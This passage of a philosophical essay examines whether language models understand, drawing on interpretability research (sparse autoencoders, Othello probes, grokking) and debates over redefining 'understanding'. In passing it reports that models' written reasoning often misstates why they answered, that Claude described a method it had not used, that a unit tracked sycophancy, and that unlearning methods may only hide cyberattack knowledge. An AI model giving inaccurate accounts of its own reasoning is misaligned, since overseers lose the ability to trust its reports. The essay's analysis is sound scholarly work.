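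- **Selection.** A process like evolution favoured the state for the information it carries. Training is the candidate here.

Chalmers sorts most theories of this kind by whether they look at a state's causes or its effects. He thinks causes are a good guide to what a state represents in perception, but a poorer guide for concepts like addition or democracy, which don't stimulate the senses. Effects are a better guide for abstract concepts, but they often fit several interpretations. Philosophers increasingly appeal to both. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they find which inputs activate a pattern in a network, then alter the pattern and see how the output changes.

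### Concepts and facts inside a model

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use such experiments to distinguish three tiers of understanding, each a matter of grasping connections. The lowest is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects the many ways one thing can appear. San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge, for example, may appear by name, as "the colored bridge in SF", in another language or in a photograph.

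Supporters of this view rely mainly on a 2024 Anthropic study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-describe the model's activity. The largest version had 34 million units, but a penalty during training kept all but about a hundred inactive at any time. Because each description uses so few units, a unit tends to correspond to something specific. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images and in text in several languages, and responded most strongly only when the bridge itself came up. The researchers then fixed the matching pattern in Claude at ten times its normal maximum. When someone asked about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The pattern therefore affects what the model produces, as well as accompanying talk of the bridge.

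Other units are harder to interpret. According to Chalmers, just under half of them seemed to make sense, and Claude itself interpreted them. One unit became active when the model was sycophantic. This needn't mean the model was using the concept of sycophancy, because a person can flatter the boss without having that concept.

The middle tier is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a model connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. For example, some of a model's weights link a pattern for the bridge to a pattern for San Francisco. Similarly, researchers found where GPT-J stored the Eiffel Tower's location and changed the stored location to Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But Chalmers reports that the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still didn't get the model to name the Eiffel Tower. A person who came to believe that the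 tower was in Rome would draw the inference in both directions, so the researchers had changed something narrower than a belief.

Better evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening they had left out of its training. They also trained probes, which are small programs that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. The probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activity so that it encoded a different disc on one square, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered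 board.

So the model was using something like a picture of the board. But a board has 64 squares and no hidden information, unlike the economy. Later researchers found that the model relied less on this picture near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were good enough.

### Adding on a circle

A system reaches the highest tier, principled understanding, when it finds a rule that unifies many facts. The clearest example is an early result about a toy model, published in 2023 by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a single-layer network only to add numbers modulo 113. In this kind of addition, numbers return to 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 100 + 50 is 150 − 113, or 37.

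There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the network was trained on only some of them. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others, as it would if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It places the numbers at equal steps around a circle, so each step is 360° / 113 ≈ 3.186°. It represents each position by the cosine and sine of its angle, and it combines two numbers by using these identities:

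cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The number 100 is at 318.6°, where the cosine is 0.7499 and the sine is −0.6615. The number 50 is at 159.3°, where the cosine is −0.9354 and the sine is 0.3536. The identities give

cos(x + y) ≈ 0.7499 × (−0.9354) − (−0.6615) × 0.3536 ≈ −0.468

sin(x + y) ≈ (−0.6615) × (−0.9354) + 0.7499 × 0.3536 ≈ 0.884

These are the cosine and sine of 117.9°, which is 37 steps of 3.186°. The two angles add up to 477.9°, but cosines and sines repeat every 360°, so the network never has to subtract 113.

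To pick an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the position it has calculated. The right answer, 37, scores 1, but 38 is only one step away and scores 0.998. To separate them, the network repeats the calculation on other circles, where each step is longer. If a step were 28 times as long, for example, 38 would score only 0.01, though 41 would score 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five circles, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

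A table would contain 12,769 entries. The entry for 100 + 50 would not help with 101 + 50, and the table could not give the answer to any sum missing from it. The circular method produces every answer with the same few operations, and it captures how the sums are related, since adding one to either number moves the result forward one step.

The researchers also disabled parts of the network at different points in training to test how well it performed using only the circular method or only what it had memorised. The circular method developed gradually while the memorised answers were still there. Training penalised large weights, and test scores peaked only after it had removed those answers. So for a while the network contained a general method that barely showed in its test scores. Networks trained without the penalty didn't make this transition.

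According to Beckmann and Queloz, the network meets the main conditions that philosophers set for understanding why something is so. It captures the structure of addition modulo 113, but that structure doesn't determine what its numerals stand for. If every numeral stood for twice its usual number, modulo 113, then "100" would mean 87, "50" would mean 100 and "37" would mean 74. "100 + 50 = 37" would still be true, since 87 + 100 = 187, which is 74 more than 113, and so would every other sum. So nothing in the network makes "1" mean one rather than two. A child who adds also counts eggs and knows that one egg is fewer than two, which rules out the doubled reading. Numerals have many such links in a large language model too, but not in this network.

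### Many mechanisms at once

Researchers have since found related methods in large models, working alongside others. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is about 92, while others compute that it ends in 5 and, more specifically, in 95. Together they produce 95. The model also combines signals when it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The words "plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, including football, and Jordan's name makes basketball more likely than the others.

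A model's capacity is so large that there is little pressure on it to use a single method for a task. Memorised passages, crude shortcuts and general methods run in parallel, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". They compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. They acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but people can notice and override them, and also try to explain many facts by a few principles. Beckmann and Queloz think this effort is part of why we trust someone who understands a subject.

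In one of their examples, a model has a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can overwhelm that circuit, so the model is less likely to accept an argument about apples being institutions than an equally valid one about apples being fruits. The contrast with people is weaker than it looks, because people's logical reasoning also depends on what an argument is about. Piantadosi and Hill make this point and add that larger models resemble people more closely in this respect.

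A model's mechanisms for recall and reasoning are at least partly separable. When Jack Merullo and colleagues removed weights that mattered for only a few inputs, the model became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage it was given.

The chatbot could therefore be using an internal model of the economy, as Ines thought, and assembling fragments of textbooks, as Paul thought, even in the same answer. Ines and Paul might have to ask which mechanism contributed more to each answer. If the chatbot explains a textbook case from memory but works out what happens when the central bank changes policy, it understands the second case better than the first, although both answers may be equally good.

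### "It only predicts the next word"

Critics often reply that a language model learns only to predict words, so there is no need to credit it with understanding. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that this argument needs two further claims. The explanation in terms of prediction must be incompatible with the explanation in terms of understanding, and it must be the better of the two.

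Explaining behavior by its mechanism is often compatible with explaining it by beliefs and desires. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reaches for a cup by describing neurons and muscles, and it is still true that she wanted coffee. Predicting words doesn't rule out reasoning either. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to solve a small logic problem or find the word some other way, and training rewards the right word in either case.

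Where two explanations do compete, Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the simpler one is better if other things are equal, but other things often aren't equal. A model multiplies matrices whether its answer is good or bad, so saying that it does so doesn't help us predict which problems it will solve. If we explain an answer by saying that the model can work out what other people believe, we can test whether it solves other problems that need this ability. Grzankowski and colleagues do think the critics' argument works in some cases, such as a model's reports of its own experiences.

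The network that learned to add modulo 113 illustrates what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Its training rewarded the same thing throughout, but it relied on memorised answers at one stage and on a general method later. The network's success is no evidence that a particular chatbot has a general method for economics, because the same training reward can accompany either memorisation or a general method.

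### Whether the model uses what researchers find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the results by standard methods. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run so many comparisons without correcting for their number that some were bound to look significant by chance.

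Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. Probes and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of a network whose weights are still random and that has therefore learned nothing. A probe is itself trained, and it may pick up information that the network contains but never uses.

The usual remedy is to intervene, as the Othello researchers did when they changed a disc in the model's internal representation of the board and got different moves. This is much better evidence than a successful probe, but Méloux and colleagues say that even causal analyses can yield convincing explanations of random networks. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against definite alternatives. The same problem arises in Beckmann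 and Queloz's own work, which found that the Othello model's internal directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, in a grid like the board's. Li and colleagues had found a weaker, more jumbled version of this pattern when they trained probes on a random encoding of the moves, so the probing method may account for part of the grid.

A researcher can also find a real pattern and give it the wrong name. Simple probes of the Othello model failed when researchers looked for "black" and "white", but were almost perfect when they looked for "mine" and "yours". Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a similar doubt about attempts to find a pattern that represents truth in language models. The statements that researchers label as true are mostly ones that experts believe, so the pattern might represent "experts believe this"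 instead. An early classifier that seemed to detect truth failed on sentences containing "not". Later researchers found patterns that carry over to new topics much better, but there is still no consensus on whether these patterns amount to beliefs.

### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede mainly object that looking inside a system can't identify its beliefs without evidence about how it behaves in different situations. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. For example, a charity's treasurer who believes that inflation will be about 3% may base her budget on 5%, because running out of money would be worse than having some left over. The 5% figure guides her calculations and fits with the other figures in her plan. Someone who found it by probing her brain could easily mistake it for what she believes.

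Distinguishing what a person believes from what she accepts for planning requires changing her situation. Suppose she believes prices will rise by 3% but plans on a higher figure because guessing too low is risky. If she had nothing to lose by guessing too low, she would say 3%. New evidence about prices would change her belief, while a larger reserve fund might change only what she accepts. Current probes aren't designed to detect such differences, and Friedman and Duede doubt it would be easy to design data for one that could.

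Goldstein and Levinstein largely agree about what is missing. They think language models clearly have internal representations, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Models' behaviour in games suggests the models may have such dispositions, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider this evidence decisive.

The objection counts against relying on internal evidence alone. The structural view doesn't require that, since it says the internal organisation has to drive behaviour. The objection is also weaker against claims about understanding than against claims about belief. A historian of chemistry can understand the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were once thought to release, without believing it. Similarly, a model whose states turned out to be acceptances rather than beliefs might still understand inflation.

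### Logging thoughts

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a more ambitious goal for this research. A thought logger would take a description of an AI system's internal workings, and perhaps of its surroundings, and keep a running list of the system's propositional attitudes. In his simple example, the log for a chess program records that the program's goal is to win, that it is 80% confident a certain queen move will win, that its goal is now to make that move, and that it makes the move.

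Chalmers says that detecting which concepts are active isn't enough, because *kill* and *humans* would both be active in a system that represented "Kill humans" and in one that represented "Don't kill humans". The log has to record the whole proposition and, as in his earthquake example, which attitude the system takes to it.

Present methods provide parts of such a log. A sparse autoencoder can list active concepts without researchers choosing them in advance, but it doesn't show how they combine. Probes can detect whole propositions, but researchers have to choose these in advance and know whether they are true. Jiahai Feng and colleagues got further by using three probes on a model that read simple statements about where people lived. One probe found the names, another found the countries, and a third found which name went with which country, so researchers could combine the results into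 propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". None of this shows how to detect goals or probabilities. The reasoning that many models write out is a convenient but unreliable log, because it often misstates why a model gave its answer and leaves out much of what influenced it.

A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes that prices are rising arguably also believes endless trivial consequences, such as that prices are rising or the Moon is made of cheese. Chalmers would therefore log only the active attitudes, or the most important ones, and he expects even this to take decades. He would also like the log to record which attitudes led to which others. Conceptual role theorists would find this especially useful. A list of active concepts might contain "inflation" and "wages", but a log of reasons could show whether the model concluded that wages would buy less *because*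 it judged that prices would rise faster than pay.

### How readable the neurons are

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that has to represent more things than it has neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated things.

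In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this explanation is mostly wrong. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He thinks many neurons only seem to lack a clear job because they have grown offshoots. For example, one that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

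Other recent work supports the same conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's neurons give about as compact a description of its processing as a sparse autoencoder does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

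One neuron in a language model supplies the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Supplying the name is the neuron's only function, and a name isn't the concept of either John, so the model must distinguish the two somewhere else.

If single neurons are this readable, researchers can study a model's own parts instead of relying on a second network whose training might have created the patterns they find. That would remove one source of false findings, but a complete explanation would still be long. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extends one of the companion's tests to 23 models. The test counts how many of its most active neurons a model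 must keep for each token to predict almost as well. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rises about twentyfold. Explaining one word from the largest model would therefore involve putting together far more parts, even if each was easy to describe.

An incomplete explanation can still reveal something that behaviour doesn't show. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that the model can no longer answer questions about the subject. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The model no longer behaves as if it understands the subject, but much of what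 it learned may still be there.

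## Whether the concept of understanding should be redesigned for machines

It is hard to say whether a model still understands cyberattacks when its developers have hidden its knowledge of them rather than removed it. People developed the word "understand" to describe one another, and what a person has learned usually shows in what they can do. Chalmers, who had explained his view of conceptual engineering in 2020, suggested in the 2023 debate that people may need to engineer new concepts of understanding.

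### Making and mending concepts

In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, Chalmers (2020) adapts a common definition of engineering, as designing, building and analysing things, to concepts. Conceptual engineers design a concept in ways such as writing a definition or choosing some clear cases. They implement it by using it and getting others to use it, and evaluate it by checking how well it serves its purpose. For example, economists designed the concept of core inflation, implemented it by persuading central banks and journalists to use it, and can evaluate it by asking whether it is a good guide to where prices are heading.

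Chalmers thinks conceptual engineering should include both making new concepts and revising old ones. Miranda Fricker introduced a new concept, "epistemic injustice", which covers, for example, the wrong a jury does to a witness when it disbelieves her because of her accent. Sally Haslanger revised an old one by analyzing the concept of a woman in terms of oppression. Herman Cappelen defines conceptual engineering more narrowly, as "assessing and improving our deficient representational devices". He acknowledges that people also make new concepts but leaves that work aside. On his definition, someone who wants to engineer the concept of understanding must first find a defect in it. Chalmers could introduce b-understanding even if nothing were wrong with the old concept, because the new one might serve a different purpose.

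A conceptual engineer also has to decide whether to attach the concept to an existing word or a new one. Chalmers thinks the choice doesn't affect what theorists can express but matters greatly in practice. Campaigners for same-sex couples could have settled for "civil union", but "marriage" already carried legal rights and prestige. A new word lacks such associations and is hard to get people to use, but an old word causes confusion when people use it in several senses. One compromise is to add a prefix to the old word, as Ned Block did when he distinguished "access consciousness" from "phenomenal consciousness".

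Chalmers has both extended an existing word and introduced new terms. In 1998 he and Andy Clark argued that a man called Otto, who keeps his memories in a notebook, believes what is written there. They could have said that Otto "e-believes" it, but Chalmers asks, "what fun would that have been?" His more serious reason is that people explain one another's actions by their beliefs, and using the same word for Otto encourages them to explain his actions in the same way. For understanding, he chose prefixes, which make it easier to distinguish the different kinds.

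Chalmers is a pluralist about concepts, so he would usually keep the old concept alongside the new one, since old concepts are seldom so inconsistent or immoral that people should get rid of them. He suggests that even someone who rejects the biological concept of a woman for other purposes might find it useful in medicine.

This could lead to far too many concepts, but Chalmers also has a standard for judging them. In the kind of philosophy that aims at truth, a concept matters because of the theses people can state with it. His example is supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if anything that duplicates the second also duplicates the first. Philosophers care about supervenience because many think that if everything is physical, the mind must supervene on the physical. B-understanding and e-understanding also meet the standard, because people can use them to assert or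 deny that a machine could b-understand grief perfectly and e-understand nothing.

### Objections to redesigning words

In the 1960s Peter Strawson objected that Rudolf Carnap's practice of replacing vague everyday concepts with exact ones changes the subject. If a pensioner asks why inflation is so high, an economist who tells her that core inflation is low hasn't answered her, because core inflation leaves out food and energy, which may be what she can't afford. Chalmers accepts the charge in many cases where the conceptual engineer uses a new word, and replies that the new subject is interesting and important. That is a good reply as long as nobody offers the result as an answer to the old question, but when the engineer keeps the old word, the subject can change without anyone noticing.

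Cappelen objects that if semantic externalism is true, individuals have little control over what a word means. Burge's patient, for example, can't make "arthritis" apply to a condition in his thigh by deciding that it does. Chalmers replies that this affects only the last step of implementation, where a change in how people use a word changes what it means. Anyone can design and evaluate a concept without controlling what others mean. And if everyone applied "marriage" to same-sex couples, it would make little practical difference if some historical link still restricted the word's reference to a man and a woman. He thinks the main difficulty is getting people to change how they talk, and says his own attempts have failed much more often than they have succeeded.

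This reply works better for "marriage" than for "understand". When the law extended marriage to same-sex couples, the rights came with the word, as intended. But it is easier to change what people apply a word to than what they conclude from it, so people who start to say that chatbots understand things may go on inferring whatever they would infer about a person, and some of those inferences may be false.

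*Conceptual Engineering*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, criticises Chalmers for beginning with a dictionary definition of "engineering" rather than with a problem to solve, as an engineer would. It argues that Chalmers would have described the activity differently if philosophers had called it "conceptual ethics", though the problem would have been the same. The essay treats concepts as tools that group things by the differences that matter to someone, so two groups can have different concepts of soil without either being the correct one. Gardeners distinguish clay soil from sandy soil because the two hold water differently, while artists who make pictures out of soil may care only about its colour.

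The criticism of Chalmers's starting definition is fair, though he calls it a first pass and says that what a thing should be matters more than what it is. He and his critic judge concepts in nearly the same way, since both ask what purpose a concept serves. The essay recommends splitting "sound" into waves in the air and what a listener experiences, which settles the old question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Chalmers splits "understanding" in much the same way.

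Some people also suspect that anyone who redesigns words wants to control how others think. Chalmers gives this suspicion some support when he observes that changing an old word's meaning is extremely difficult unless one is very powerful, very lucky or in a small community. But people can reject a definition that someone proposes and argues for, so the worry is more serious when someone can change a word without arguing. A company that sells chatbots could call high test scores "understanding" in its advertisements until customers stopped noticing, and would profit from everything they still associated with the word. An unfamiliar term such as "b-understanding" is less useful for this because listeners can tell that they don't know what it means.

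### What the concept is for

To follow the essay's advice about "understand", one has to know what problem the concept solves. Queloz and Beckmann, who distinguished three tiers of understanding in language models, propose in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) that the concept helps people find others who are competent.

People depend on others to fly planes and treat illnesses, so they need to know who will still succeed when conditions change. Queloz and Beckmann call this ability robust competence. A record of past successes takes a long time to collect, usually covers routine cases, and may not distinguish someone who has memorised the answers from someone who can work them out. Asking for an explanation or posing a hard case is often quicker. A new driver may know only to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic can work out what would fix the problem because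 he knows that fluid from the radiator cools the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block it. On this hypothesis, people look for understanding as a sign of robust competence, and use it to decide whom to trust and learn from.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding is only one source of competence, against philosophers who would identify the two. Achilles won his battles mainly because of his strength and reflexes, whereas Kepler predicted the positions of the planets because he had grasped how they move. Their account of what the word "understanding" is for leads them to identify understanding with what Kepler had, a mental model that captures how the parts of a subject depend on each other.

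They connect such models with compression, the shortening of a description. Suppose someone records whether it rains in each hour of the year, writing 1 for rain and 0 for dry. This takes 24 digits a day, or 8,760 a year. If rain always came in a single six-hour band each day, she would need only the hour when it began. There are 19 possible hours, which a code of five digits can cover. If it takes 100 digits to state the rule, the year's record shrinks to 100 + 365 × 5 = 1,925 digits. In general, a model M compresses data D if

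L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L(M) is the length of the model's description, L(D|M) is the length of what remains to be recorded once one has the model, and L(D) is the length of the data without it.

Many computer scientists have said that understanding is simply compression. Queloz and Beckmann disagree. A clerk could shorten the astronomer Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions by abbreviating words that recur in them. Kepler shortened them by finding three laws. Only Kepler's version predicts where Venus will be next month, because it captures a pattern in how the planets move rather than in how the tables are written.

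People have reason to keep L(M) small because their memories are limited, they need to convince others quickly that they know what they are doing, and they teach. A system trained only for accurate prediction is under less pressure to keep it small, and may succeed by means that nobody can summarise, which Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding. This weakens one of the usual tests of understanding. A short, clear explanation is good evidence that a person has a model of the subject, because people struggle to explain a subject that way without one, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot that has learned from countless explanations written by others.

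Queloz and Beckmann's hypothesis explains why people ask who understands engines or preeclampsia, but it does less to explain why they want their friends to understand them. The widow who hopes that her chatbot understands her grief isn't looking for someone to rely on in difficult cases. Queloz and Beckmann may have found the concept's main function, but they support the hypothesis mostly by showing how much it would explain, and other uses of the word might call for a different redesign.

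### One sentence about a patient

A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant comes to a hospital with severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are mildly raised. The hospital's AI system suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. A colleague tells the doctor on duty, in front of the patient's husband, "This system understands the patient's condition."

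If everyone keeps using "understand" in its ordinary sense, the doctor will infer roughly what she would about another doctor. She may expect the system to explain its diagnosis, reconsider if a new result doesn't fit, and know what else to check. The husband may think it knows how frightened his wife is, since "condition" can mean her disease or the state she is in. Both are using ordinary English correctly. But Chen and colleagues point out that assumptions connecting performance with understanding in people may not hold for machines. They give the example of GPT-4, which scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. A law graduate with that score has probably also gained experience and abilities that the exam doesn't test directly, but the score is weaker evidence of them in a model.

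With Chalmers's prefix, the colleague would say, "This system b-understands preeclampsia." The doctor may infer that the system behaves as if it understood the disease, including when someone changes the details of a case. Nobody who knows the term will infer that the system has feelings. But the doctor can't tell from this sentence how the system reaches its answers, which she may want to know before relying on it in an unusual case. She would need a third term for that. The husband has never heard of b-understanding, and the colleague may drop the prefix when she is in a hurry.

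The hospital could also avoid using the word "understand" for machines. In 2022 Murray Shanahan advised people to keep reminding themselves how language models work, and to be careful about saying that the models know or believe things. He didn't propose a ban, but a hospital could adopt one. The colleague might then say that the system's output was "preeclampsia" and that the system scored 95% on a test of medical diagnosis. The doctor could infer that the system has a good record, and the husband would be unlikely to infer that it sympathises.

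Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a doctor can't rely on a system's accuracy score alone. Two systems might both score 95%, one of them by using shortcuts that will fail on this patient. She could check how the system did on similar patients, but which patients are similar depends on what disease this one has, which is what she was trying to find out. So she has to ask how the system produced its answer, and in particular whether the answer depended on how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together. She is then distinguishing understanding from parroting, whatever words she uses. Queloz and Beckmann call this the reintroduction argument, because she has reintroduced the concept she tried to avoid.

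The argument shows that she needs the distinction, but not that she needs the word "understand". She could ask whether the system "tracks the structure of the disease", which wouldn't suggest to the husband that it sympathises with his wife. Queloz and Beckmann answer that anyone who draws the distinction has conceded the debate. This is true of critics who say that models only match patterns. But someone who takes Shanahan's advice may be worried about the other things people infer from "understand", and can draw the distinction without accepting those inferences.

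### A definition for machines

The last option is to keep the word and redefine it for machines, as Queloz and Beckmann do in their September 2026 manuscript. They think the ordinary concept is defective when applied to language models because it leads people to expect that someone's understanding of a subject has a single basis, which shows in everything they do with the subject. A person who can explain how to add two numbers can normally also add them and spot a mistake. But when asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the carrying method that children learn at school, which was not the method it had used.

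Queloz and Beckmann once compared a language model to a committee, but now compare it to a jury whose members change every morning. The new jurors know the case only from notes that earlier jurors left. Nobody is in charge, but the jury has to give one verdict on the last day. Queloz and Beckmann call this condition polyphony, after the literary critic Mikhail Bakhtin's description of Dostoevsky's novels as containing many independent voices.

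On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case when its output comes from "sound circuitry". Circuitry is sound to the extent that it represents the relevant parts of the subject and how they depend on each other, and uses this in a way that would reliably give correct answers. It has to meet four conditions:

- it is present in the model;
- the case activates it;
- the model applies it to the case correctly;
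- it controls the output, so that worse mechanisms don't outweigh it.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of the pregnant woman and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. It suggested visual disturbances first and protein in the urine second, both signs of preeclampsia. The prompt didn't name the disease, but the researchers found features for it inside the model and traced the suggestions back to them. When they suppressed these features, the model's first suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. This is good evidence that all four conditions were met, though only for a single case in an older model.

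A model can also fail at a task despite having the information or mechanisms it needs. Beckmann, Queloz and a third researcher recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from the internal activity of the model trained on taxi journeys, which had earlier seemed to have a false one. On unusually long trips and forced detours, the model represented its position on the map too weakly and lost track of it. In another experiment, language models failed to balance brackets because poor mechanisms outweighed good ones, and researchers raised their accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by strengthening the good ones.

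Success can be just as misleading. Researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it did so reliably, but it relied partly on which actors the reviews mentioned. When the researchers replaced an actor's name with one that usually appeared in reviews of the opposite kind, the classification often changed.

Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its hold, meaning how reliably that circuitry governs the model's behavior. Shallow understanding with a firm hold and deep understanding with a weak hold can both produce patchy results, but they need different remedies. A model with shallow understanding needs more pre-training, while later training may be enough for one that has good circuitry but doesn't use it. The model with hidden knowledge of cyberattacks may have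 deep understanding with almost no hold, which describes it better than simply saying that it does or doesn't understand.

If the colleague used the word in this sense, the doctor could infer that she has some reason to trust the system on cases like this one, but not that its explanation would match what it did. The husband would draw the same conclusions as before, because nobody has told him about the new definition. Chalmers expects this confusion when conceptual engineers reuse an old word.

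The definition also makes understanding hard to check. Queloz and Beckmann themselves hypothesize that people care about understanding partly because a few questions reveal it faster than a long track record would. To establish it in a model, researchers have to analyze the model's internal processing, which may take longer than running ten thousand test cases. Even then, they can't conclude much from finding that a circuit they know to be sound is inactive, because the model may be using another. When researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for connections sufficient for the same task, they found several sets with little overlap. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that specialists might examine a system once on behalf of thousands of doctors, and that no number of past successes can show what the model will do with a new kind of case. The first point depends on how well the specialists' findings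 apply to cases they haven't examined, and test results have the same limitation.

People who think that understanding requires experience, or the right causal history, will add that the new definition changes the subject. Queloz and Beckmann can answer that it preserves the connection between understanding and trust. But the definition is less useful for the concept's other purpose, which is to identify whom to learn from. Claude's explanation of carrying would teach a child a good way to add, even though Claude had used a different method. If a machine's ability to do something well and its ability to explain it well can have separate causes, saying that the machine understands can't guarantee both.

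### One concept or two

Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, doubts that philosophers should try to design the right concept. Following Wittgenstein, he thinks concepts get their content from what people do with them, and that many change a little as they travel from one activity to another. People use "explanation" differently when they discuss why someone is angry and when they teach calculus, and neither use is the real one. What counts as understanding also depends on who is being judged. A child can understand something well for a four-year-old, and the standard for understanding calculus is different for a pupil, an engineer and a mathematics professor.

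Stokhof objects that conceptual engineers treat understanding as something a system should definitely have or lack, and asks what authority philosophers have to decide which concepts are good. The first objection doesn't fit the proposals for machines very well. Chalmers expects to find several useful concepts related to the word "understanding", and Queloz and Beckmann's definition comes in degrees and applies only to a stated range of cases. The question about authority is a good one, but it also arises on Stokhof's view. He says that how well these systems fit into human activities will settle whether people say they understand, and companies have a good deal of influence over that fit.

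For Stokhof, understanding is an ability that people show in action as well as in speech. If someone says that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands but can't find either on a map, we wouldn't say that he knows where it is. Stokhof argues that chatbots don't understand language the way people do, because they have no bodies, and that saying they understand it "forks" the concept into two. The map is no longer a good test, since models that process images can often find a city on one. He thinks the fork might disappear if machines came to act in the world much as people do, depending on the action. Someone who phones a restaurant and a program that contacts its computer have both booked a table. It is less clear that a program that sends a kind message has done what a friend does with a silent hug.

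Forking the concept of understanding into one for people and another for machines would prevent some bad inferences. If the husband knew that "machine understanding" was a separate concept, he wouldn't assume that the system felt anything for his wife. But the doctor needs to compare the system with people. If the system diagnoses preeclampsia and a junior doctor diagnoses gallstones, she wants to know which of them understands cases like this better. With two concepts, she couldn't ask that until someone said what they have in common.

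A separate concept of understanding for machines would also make them harder to criticize. Someone who says that a chatbot only seems to understand inflation is holding it to a standard that also applies to economists. If machines had their own standard, a developer could answer each failure by saying that machine understanding is simply like that. A separate concept would also hide similarities between machines and people. Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that human brains also do many things at once, though they think a person's abilities are integrated enough for the ordinary concept to work.

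The alternative is to divide understanding by the job each concept does, and to let every concept apply to both people and machines. Chalmers's terms already work this way, since a teacher can b-understand inflation just as a chatbot can. The evidence for understanding has to differ, however. A vet and a doctor mean the same thing by "fever", though a temperature of 39 °C is normal in a dog and a fever in a child. Queloz and Beckmann's own work could fit this pattern. *Why We Care About Understanding* defines understanding, for any cognitive system, as having a model of a subject that makes the subject more predictable. Their second definition could then specify what to look for in a language model.

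The doctor could then ask the same question about the system and the junior doctor, but check the answers differently. She could learn a lot about the junior doctor from ten minutes of questions. For the system, she would need to know which version the hospital was running, whether anyone had tested it on pregnant women with more than one illness, and whether changing an irrelevant detail changed its diagnosis.

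## Tests of whether models apply concepts consistently

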